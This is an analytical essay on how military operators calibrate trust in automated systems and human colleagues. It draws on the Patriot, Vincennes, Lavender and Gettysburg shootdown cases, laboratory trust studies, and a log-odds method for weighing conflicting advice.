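Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not, while civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is a good habit, and the researchers treat it as a sign of better calibration, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on how often the advice was right.

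The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This would mean that training did nothing to reduce undertrust, but the figure probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those where the AI and the cadet gave the same answer.

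The AI would have been right in about 258 of those rounds. The analysis counts 229 cases in which cadets rejected its correct advice, but for all of them to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong at least 89% of the time. Most of the 229 were probably cases in which cadets were already right and had nothing to change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cadets resist bad advice than that they refuse good advice.

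People's written accounts of their own decisions are weaker evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But someone who defers to a machine may not realise it, or may come up with their own reasons for the choice afterwards.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

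In both shootdowns, the Patriot software had misclassified the aircraft. It took the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a review of the human factors behind the shootdowns.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded queries from friendly forces, had failed. The British government found that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft (The Register, 2004). The crew may have trusted the machine's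 label too much, but they also had little time and few means to check it.

The F/A-18 case was different because the launch was unintended. After the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that people could check again before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

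The tactical director had not yet accepted the software's advice to fire. The director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, so doubting the label would not have been enough to prevent the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the director could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

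Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until a person approves. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in this mode and a person approved firing on a misidentified track. Requiring a person's approval is not enough to prevent such errors if that person has learned to agree with the software.

#### Why crews trusted the software

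The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

Even a very low error rate was dangerous because there were so many friendly aircraft. Two fatal misclassifications in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the software almost never mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile would have trusted its warnings far too much.

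Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of testing, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since nearly every aircraft over Iraq was American or British. The crews believed they were shooting at missiles, but Coyle's point was a reason to doubt the system's missile label. He argued that if the system could not tell an aircraft from a missile, it needed much stricter rules for firing.

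The Army had earlier warnings too. The Defense Science Board reported that the IFF system had performed poorly in training exercises, and Hawley found that operational tests had revealed the classification problem, but training never covered it. Crews overtrusted Patriot because the Army had trained them with fixed drills in a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question".

Information about faults had failed to reach Patriot crews before. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes an earlier fault that made the computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had written a fix but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A crew that doesn't know about such a fault has no reason to doubt a normal-looking screen.

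Better training also has limits. The Army general who asked for Hawley's review wanted to know how to keep operators vigilant through almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. After 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that expecting them to do it reliably is often unreasonable. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would at least keep them from spending a whole shift watching a machine.

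### Patriot compared with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships, can do much the same as Patriot. Both can identify tracks automatically and, in their most automatic modes, fire unless a person intervenes. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two services use them very differently:

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine favour human decisions |
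| Identifying a track | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several sailors take part and can do the work by hand |
| Attitude to faults | Training left out known misclassifications | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Notable failure | Crews fired on tracks that the software had misclassified | A crew misreported information that the system had right |

In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack.

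The crew of the *Vincennes* may have failed to take in the information Aegis displayed, rather than distrusted the system. Ding includes the *Vincennes* among the accidents he traces to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. Aegis could have had the right information but presented it in a way that a crew under stress misread.

The Navy's approach wasn't consistently cautious either. The 1991 manual warned about faulty IFF equipment, but also told crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply.

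The worst of the three shootdowns happened under the policy that favoured human judgement, so favouring it doesn't remove the danger. But three shootdowns in different wars aren't enough to tell which service had the better policy.

### When rejecting good advice costs more

If the American Patriot crews in Iraq had refused to act on any of the 11 missile warnings, the three airmen would have lived, but nine ballistic missiles would have gone unopposed. If those missiles had killed an average of one person each, refusing every warning would have led to three times as many deaths as accepting every warning did. The crews needed a way to identify the two bad warnings, and trusting every warning less would not have given them that.

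Refusing a machine's advice is even riskier in a large attack. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but thinks a high level of automation is necessary against many missiles at once. If ten missiles arrive over two minutes and a crew takes 30 seconds to check each one, the crew can check only four.

The Air Force created this risk when it responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

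How much doubt is enough to reject advice also depends on what the machine recommends. On the *Vincennes*, holding fire risked an attack on the ship, while firing risked killing everyone on an airliner. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, and killed 37 sailors. If the crew expected an attack to be about as deadly, and p was the chance that the aircraft was the airliner, then holding fire would save more lives on average when:

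290 × p > 37 × (1 − p)

This is true whenever p is above about 0.11. The crew could have thought the aircraft was very probably a fighter and still have had good reason to hold fire.

### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published claims by Israeli intelligence officers that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a manual check of a sample that the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

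The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

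If the officers' account is right, the check could not have caught most of the errors. A 10% error rate among 37,000 names would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and any man among them would pass a check that the target was male. An extra minute would have helped only if the officer used it to look for evidence that the person was not a militant.

Automation bias describes only some of these cases. An officer who assumes that the program is always right trusts it too much, but a commander who approves its use knowing that one name in ten is wrong may have judged its accuracy correctly. The objection to the commander's decision is that it accepts too many deaths of people who were not militants, which better-calibrated trust would not resolve.

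The army's records could help settle the dispute over the checks. If 10% of the names were wrong and analysts examined each one properly, they should have rejected roughly 10%. A much lower rejection rate would suggest that they were missing most of the errors.

### Whether fast targeting leaves time for review

The US war on Iran in 2026 raised the same question on a larger scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly relied heavily on Maven to get senior commanders the information they needed for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, an Army unit using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

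Supporters of this speed argue that commanders still make the decision, while the software does the slow work of gathering information. Some scholars cited by Kahn and her co-authors fear that people will instead passively accept the software's output. Either could happen, depending on what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts the work of preparing a target from ten hours to six minutes, staff who prepare the same number of targets have almost ten hours to check each one, but staff who prepare a hundred times as many have no extra time.

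A smaller staff also means fewer people see each target. Most of the 2,000 people in the older cell were probably not there to check for mistakes, but someone who assembles a file by hand may notice that a photograph is old or that two records conflict. An outdated record like the one reportedly behind the Minab strike is easier to miss when software assembles the file and one person approves it.

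Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system. The group calls this a design problem rather than an operator problem, and wants certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot supports part of this argument, since its automatic mode gave operators few chances to intervene. But commanders still choose how many targets to strike each day after the software is in use, and they can lower that number whenever reviewers fall behind.

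A military could measure how quickly its reviewers can reliably check targets by including deliberately wrong ones in their queue during exercises. If reviewers reject most of these at one pace but approve them at a faster one, the faster pace leaves too little time for review.

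## How operators weigh a human teammate against a machine

Software may classify a track as hostile while a colleague at the next battery says it is a friendly jet. If the software correctly identifies 95% of tracks and the colleague 80%, the operator should usually side with the software. But operators seldom have such figures. The maker may have tested the software on thousands of tracks, while probably nobody has tested the colleague on more than a few dozen. The operator has to judge the colleague by other signs, such as how long they have worked together and how sure the colleague sounds.

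### What operators judge a colleague by

Shared training is probably the best of these signs, because exercises are among the few occasions when operators are told the right answer afterwards. An operator who has trained for a month with a colleague has seen some of the colleague's calls turn out right and others wrong. The operator has also learned how the colleague talks, including whether "pretty sure" means 60% or 95%.

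Past conduct is easier to misapply, because much of what people learn about each other over years of serving together is irrelevant to the radar track in front of them. A colleague may be punctual, honest and calm under fire but still be poor at telling a jet from a cruise missile on the screen.

Operators who don't know a teammate have to judge them by their role. Meyerson, Weick and Kramer (1996), in *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups*, described how members of film crews and other short-lived teams trust one another from the first day because each holds a recognised job. Armed forces depend on this "swift trust" whenever a pilot follows the instructions of a controller they have never met. It is reasonable if everyone in the job has passed the same tests, but operators may also extend it to someone who was given the job last week just to fill a vacancy.

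Rank is a weaker guide because, although it usually reflects experience, a captain may have less recent practice reading a console than the petty officer who sits at it every day. Rank also affects what people are willing to say, so silence from a junior colleague doesn't always mean agreement.

Operators can hear in a colleague's voice how confident or alarmed they are. People tend to believe confident speakers, at least until they catch them in a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged witnesses' testimony. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it than if they had been unsure, and afterwards the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

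A colleague who admits doubt gives the operator useful information. Suppose a colleague feels sure about half of their calls, and is right on 90% of those but only 55% of the rest. If they say which calls are which, the operator knows when to act and when to look for more evidence. If they sound equally sure of every call, the operator can only treat each one as 72.5% likely to be right.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

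Many people start with higher expectations of a machine than of a person. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) called this the "perfect automation" schema in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*. In three experiments, nearly 275 students did a visual detection task with help from a machine or a person. The students favoured the machine in their reports, but they were more likely to neglect its help than a person's. They also relied too much on themselves with either kind of help.

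The proposed explanation is that people expect a colleague to make mistakes, so they learn little from one mistake, but are shocked when a supposedly perfect machine makes one. But high expectations alone would not produce a large difference in lost trust. In the beta model of trust, suppose two operators' starting expectations each carry the weight of ten past cases, and failures and successes count equally. If one operator trusts a machine at 0.95 and the other trusts a colleague at 0.70, a single failure lowers trust in the machine to 0.86 and in the colleague to 0.64, losses of about 9 and 6 points.

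An operator will lose much more trust than that only if they also believe that a machine's error means something different from a person's. They may think that a person who makes an error has had a lapse, but that a machine that makes one is broken. This is sometimes correct, since a faulty program will usually repeat its error in the same conditions. It is a mistake if the machine gets 5% of its answers wrong even when it is working normally.

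#### Errors on easy cases

Some errors reduce trust in a machine more than others. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants search for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants, the aid failed only on difficult images, and for others it failed on easy ones. The second group trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult images, and performed worse overall.

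A human teammate who can't recognise a bomber in clear weather is unlikely to recognise one in jamming, so it is sensible to trust them less with hard tasks after they fail an easy one. This inference is less reliable for machines, because people and machines find different things difficult. Michael Mayer points out that image-recognition software is easily confused and can fail to interpret context that a person would grasp, although machines far exceed people at applying rules to large amounts of data. An aid that mistakes a flock of birds for a drone may still measure a missile's speed better than any operator.

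#### Where later studies disagree

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, reviewed research on both kinds of trust. They concluded that people apply many of their habits from dealing with other people to machines, but still see and react to machines somewhat differently.

*Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems* reports two experiments that varied whether an adviser was described as a human or a machine, and as an expert or a novice. People who only read the descriptions thought machines would be more reliable than humans. Yet they trusted a human expert more than an "expert" machine, and a "novice" machine more than a human novice. Other participants then screened luggage with advisers that were right 90% or 70% of the time. At 70%, the expert machine's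 errors led people to follow its advice less than the human expert's. This supports the idea that errors reduce trust in machines more sharply than trust in humans, but only for machines that people had reason to think were good.

In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues found that people forgave errors by an AI, a human expert and a human novice about equally. They ran an online experiment with simulated medical X-rays and told participants that their help came from one of these three advisers. The help was perfect at first, then contained errors, then became perfect again. People trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after the errors and recovered afterwards.

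The human's expertise explains part of the disagreement, because both of the later teams found that people trusted a human expert more than an expert machine or an AI. When an experiment compares a machine with a stranger who has no particular expertise, participants will tend to trust the machine more. It is still unsettled whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. The participants in the X-ray experiment may also have had more experience of software that makes mistakes than students had in 2002.

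An air-defence operator weighs a particular program against a particular colleague. If the colleague is an experienced aircraft spotter, the research gives little reason to expect the operator to be biased towards the software before either has made an error.

### Sharing responsibility with a colleague

Operators can share the blame with a colleague whose advice turns out to be wrong, but they may expect to take it alone if they followed software. This difference could change how much their decisions depend on trust.

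In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) describe two simulated process-control experiments in which operators could hand part of the work to automation or to a supposed human partner, which was actually the same automatic controller. In both cases, operators handed over more work when they trusted the partner more, but this link was weaker with the supposed human.

In the second experiment, operators who thought they looked untrustworthy to their partner were more likely to hand over the work, but only when the partner was human. An operator at the battery might similarly defer to a colleague because they suspect the colleague has a low opinion of them, even if their own reading of the track is better. Lewandowsky and colleagues conclude that people who work together would benefit from knowing more accurately how others see them. This problem doesn't arise with software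 because it has no opinion of the operator.

A second person doesn't necessarily make a team more careful with its machines. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce automation bias errors among professional pilots. Each pilot may leave the checking to the other. A commander who wants two checks probably has to name the person responsible for each one.

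#### When the stakes rise

Two convoy experiments had opposite results on whether people turn to humans or machines when danger increases. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation* (Lyons and Stokes, 2012), 40 people chose a convoy's route using advice from a person and information from an automated map. They followed the person's advice less on high-risk routes, but did not report any change in how much they intended to rely on the person or the map.

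Pearson and colleagues (2016) extended this work with 126 participants, who had to choose the safest route when a human and an automated tool disagreed. Participants trusted the human more as perceived risk rose, and trusted the automation less as workload rose.

The two results could both be true, because the clearest finding in the first experiment was about what people did and the second was about how much they trusted. People could trust the human more and still follow the map. Neither experiment supports a simple rule that soldiers under pressure turn to machines. The workload finding is also a problem for anyone who buys automation to help overworked staff, since those staff may be the least inclined to trust it.

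### Repairing trust after an error

A colleague who has made a bad call can apologise, explain what went wrong or deny that it was their fault. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) compared apologies with denials in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, using accusations against a job applicant. An apology repaired more trust when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial repaired more when it concerned integrity. Apologising also worked better if later evidence showed that the person was guilty, and denial worked better if it showed that they were innocent.

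This fits the reasons for trusting someone. A colleague who admits to misreading an altitude can learn to avoid the mistake with practice, but one who admits to inventing an altitude could do it again whenever it suits them.

A robot can apologise and make promises, as a human teammate can. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested whether this could repair trust, using a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. After making a mistake, the robot apologised, promised to do better or gave the person further reasons to trust it. Each approach could work if the robot used it when it next asked for the person's trust, but none worked immediately after the mistake.

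The robot's promise did not improve its navigation, so a well-timed apology can restore trust in an aid that is still faulty. Explanations can also create unwarranted trust, as Dzindolet and colleagues found in their study using slides of camouflaged soldiers. After an error, the operator needs to know what has changed. For example, a colleague might now read the altitude twice before reporting it, or an engineer might have corrected the software and tested it on the tracks it got wrong.

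Good performance can restore trust too, but not reliably. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people recommendations about which colour was dominant in an image, and changed how reliable the recommendations were over 300 trials. When the aid started well and got worse, trust fell, as it should have. But trust also fell in a group whose aid started at 50% reliability and steadily improved. In a second experiment, trust rose with an aid that started at 70% and improved. A unit that receives unfinished software and waits for updates may therefore teach its operators to distrust the finished version. The same is probably true of a new colleague who starts work before they are ready, although these experiments tested only automation.

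### Adding up conflicting advice

An operator who knows how accurate each adviser is can use a standard method to combine their advice when they disagree. Each adviser gets a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the chance that the adviser is right. The operator adds up the weights on each side and goes with the larger total.

| Adviser's accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
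| 70% | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

This is Bayes' rule in another form, because taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition. An adviser who is right half the time gets no weight, because their advice is no better than tossing a coin. The weights grow faster than accuracy does near the top, so an adviser who is right 99% of the time counts for more than twice as much as one who is right 90% of the time.

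Suppose three colleagues independently say that a track is friendly, and each is right 70% of the time. Their combined weight is 3 × 0.847, or 2.54. One machine that is right 90% of the time says that the track is hostile, with a weight of 2.20. Together the colleagues outweigh the machine, although each of them is much less accurate. The difference is only 0.34, which means that the track is friendly with a probability of only about 59%.

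Small changes reverse the answer:

| What changes | Weight for friendly | Weight for hostile | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.54 | 2.20 | Friendly (59%) |
| Each colleague is right 65% of the time | 1.86 | 2.20 | Hostile (58%) |
| The machine is right 93% of the time | 2.54 | 2.59 | Hostile (51%) |
| Two colleagues are repeating the third | 0.85 | 2.20 | Hostile (79%) |

The weights are also based on the assumption that friendly and hostile tracks are equally common, and that each adviser is equally accurate on both. If three tracks in four are friendly, the operator should add log(3), or 1.10, to the friendly side. In the original example, software that is right 95% of the time classifies the track as hostile, and a colleague who is right 80% of the time calls it friendly. The adjustment lowers the chance that the track is hostile from 83% to 61%. Whether 61% is enough to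 fire depends on how harmful it would be to fire on a friendly track or to spare a hostile one.

#### Why operators seldom know the figures

Operators learn the outcomes of too few of a colleague's calls to estimate that colleague's accuracy precisely. If a colleague is right 70% of the time and the operator learns the outcomes of 20 calls, the colleague will usually have got between 10 and 18 right. The operator could therefore estimate the colleague's accuracy at anything from 50% to 90%, which gives a weight of anything from 0 to 2.20.

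A machine can be tested far more than a human teammate, but its score applies only to the test conditions. A score of 90% on a test range without jamming is weak evidence of how accurate the machine will be under jamming. With either a human or a machine, the operator needs to know how accurate the adviser is on this type of track, in current conditions and in its present state.

Independence is even harder to judge. Three colleagues on the same radio circuit may all say "friendly" because the first one did. A colleague may have looked at the same software before giving an opinion, and then their agreement with it adds little. The operator can sometimes find out in a few seconds by asking "Did you see that yourself?", which can be more useful than getting another opinion.

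An operator who can't estimate the weights can still apply the general lessons they imply. One adviser with a very good record can outweigh several mediocre ones, colleagues who agree should count fully only if they examined the evidence separately, and a colleague's judgment should count for less when they doubt it. For example, a colleague who is right on 90% of the calls they feel sure about should get a weight of 2.20 on those calls and 0.20 on the others.

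### The *Vincennes* and the reports of a descending aircraft

On 3 July 1988, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, while the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The airliner climbed steadily for seven minutes until two missiles from the cruiser hit it at 13,500 feet. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, which contradicted each other.

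The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. A sailor querying its transponder picked up a brief military signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The equipment does not follow a moving target automatically, and the sailor had set it to the area around the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification.

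Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita credit the ship's Aegis system with correctly identifying a civilian aircraft. The system did hold the airliner's civilian transponder code and record its climb, but people had to identify the type of aircraft themselves. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do so.

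Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly. But when the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began to report over the ship's internal circuit that it was descending. He repeated this at every gap in the conversation, and by the end he was yelling. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on as fact. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Captain William Rogers decided to fire.

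| Person | What he relied on | What could have corrected him |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical information coordinator | Apparently his belief that an F-14 was attacking | His own console, which should have shown a climb |
| Air-warfare adviser | The coordinator's spoken reports | The console directly in front of him |
| Captain Rogers | The adviser's word | His own console, which he did not normally use |

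The adviser explained his decision by saying that he had worked with these sailors and knew them to be reliable. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers in turn trusted the adviser because he was a fully qualified officer who had served on the ship for five years. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, and he thought his operators read the consoles better than he did.

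So both officers heard the men's reports but did not look at the machine's reading, which means they never weighed one against the other. Their trust may have been justified by the sailors' usual work, but it did not allow for the state the coordinator was in. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the adviser should have noticed the tone of reports that must have seemed "increasingly hysterical". Shouting can mean that the danger is urgent or that the person is no longer thinking clearly, and either is a reason to check the altitude.

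Agreement between colleagues didn't help either. Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but according to Crowe it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. If all four had read the altitude for themselves, and each was right 70% of the time, their combined weight would have been 3.39, compared with 0.85 if the other three had only heard it from the coordinator.

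Role-based trust failed less obviously. Rogers had reasonably moved his best air-warfare officer into the seat beside him. An inexperienced officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training filled the vacated post of anti-air warfare coordinator, so the team still looked complete. Crist concluded that the change removed a check on the reports from the consoles.

#### How investigators explained the false reports

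Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. The medical team pointed to stress, fatigue and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person sees or remembers what fits the attack they expect. The coordinator was certain that he was watching an F-14 attack, and the team wrote that under such pressure "the mind may reject incongruent data". Crist found this the most reasonable explanation, but Crowe acknowledged that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the reports with the data.

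*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history for the US Navy, gives a more mechanical explanation. The airliner was first tracked as 4474. Aegis then matched it with a track from another American ship, USS *Sides*, and gave it that ship's number for the track, 4131. The computer reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending, but the answer described the jet instead of the airliner.

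The two explanations are compatible. The changed number could explain where a false altitude came from, and the expectation of an attack could explain why nobody questioned it. But they suggest different remedies, which are training and a second person to check if the cause was stress, and a system that warns users when a track's number changes if the cause was the number. The changed number also doesn't fully explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent, if his console was following the airliner as Crist assumed.

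Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the adviser's last report may have been pivotal, and censured him for passing on inaccurate information. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had not answered its warnings and could have attacked from that height. He also argued that a captain cannot check every piece of data in a battle. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure.

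Crowe was right that nobody can check everything, but he also recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm reports that change the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire. The report that the aircraft was descending was one of these, and a glance at a console was enough to check it. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe himself repeated the error after the battle, first telling the public that the airliner had been diving.

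#### The captain who said nothing

The commander of the *Sides*, David Carlson, was watching the same aircraft. He had heard it identified as an F-14 and tested this. His crew radioed warnings and got no answer, then pointed the ship's missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter should have reacted, but this aircraft did not. It kept climbing and sent out no radar signals typical of an F-14, and Carlson correctly judged that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had.

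Carlson trusted the radar on the *Vincennes* so much that he did not speak to the people there. He was right about the radar, but he wrongly assumed that they were using what it showed. The adviser on the ship did not look at a machine because he trusted his colleagues too much.

### The *Gettysburg* and the friendly jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025.

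This time, faulty equipment was part of the problem. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and failed altogether for about three hours that evening, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The identification friend or foe system had also been failing on and off, sometimes showing old data or failing to match its data with other sensors.

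Such faults are most dangerous when the crew does not know about them. TWZ reports that the sailors on duty did not know the identification system was not working. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. The jets appeared on the screens as unknown contacts, although "multiple data points" should have shown that they were friendly, according to the findings quoted by The Washington Times (2025).

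The adviser weights show why that knowledge matters. Suppose an enemy never sends a friendly reply, and friends and enemies are equally likely. If a working system misses only 5% of friends, the lack of a reply makes an enemy 20 times as likely as a friend, which is a weight of 3.00. If faults hide the replies of half the friends, an enemy is only twice as likely, and the weight falls to 0.69. A single colleague who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If that colleague says "those are ours", a sailor should believe the system when it is working and the colleague when it is faulty, but a sailor who doesn't know about the fault will believe the system both times.

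Watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide "forceful backup", according to the findings quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the crew missed warning signs, did not voice concerns and relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

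Some messages crews did send had no effect. As the jets returned, some communications went unacknowledged, and observers on the *Gettysburg* believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. The carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. Sailors ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A sender who gets no acknowledgement cannot tell whether the other person understood, disagreed or never heard the message, so they should send it again.

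Lack of shared experience probably made this worse. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion and the missing backup among the causes. One official told the investigators that the group had needed a joint exercise longer than two days, so that people could find out what did not work and try something else. Sailors who barely know the staff on another ship can still trust them because of their roles, but have had little chance to learn whose silence is normal or how firmly they can object.

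Besides familiarity, a team needs the habit of questioning people it trusts. The officers on the *Vincennes* knew each other well and trusted a false report because of it. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the strike group's battle watch captain then gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

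## How trust in one person or machine affects trust in the others

Suppose an operator supervises four drones that photograph vehicles and label each vehicle friendly or hostile. Drone 1 has a faulty camera and gets 30% of its labels wrong, while the other three are always right. The operator has noticed a few wrong labels and must decide what they imply about each drone and about the group.

### Trust in a component and trust in the system

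Component trust is what the operator expects of one drone, and system trust is what the operator expects of all four working together. *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (2023) builds component trust from a teammate's estimated capability, predictability and integrity, and adopts the working hypothesis that the weakest component limits system trust. It adds that a weak member need not hold back the team when the others can do the job without it. In that case, the operator can leave drone 1 behind and send the other three.

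How far an operator should trust a group of drones as a whole depends on how many of them must be right for the job to succeed. Suppose one of four drones is right 70% of the time, the other three are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. A mission that needs all four to be right will succeed only 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.95³), which is worse than the weakest drone alone. If those figures are instead each drone's chance of spotting a convoy, and one sighting is enough, the group will almost never miss it.

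Psychologists also use "system-wide trust" for a habit of judging every part of a system by the same standard. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with a component-specific strategy loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with a system-wide strategy also loses trust in the car's other automated features. Researchers use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where one poor component lowers trust in good ones.

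### What the pull-down effect costs

An operator who trusts all four drones equally might settle on their average accuracy, 92.5%. That trust is 7.5 points too low for the three good drones and 22.5 points too high for drone 1.

The cost shows up in where the operator looks. Suppose each drone labels 100 vehicles, and the operator can always find the right answer by checking the photograph:

| What the operator checks | Checks | Wrong labels accepted |
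|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 |
| A quarter of each drone's labels | 100 | About 22 |
| All of drone 1's labels | 100 | 0 |
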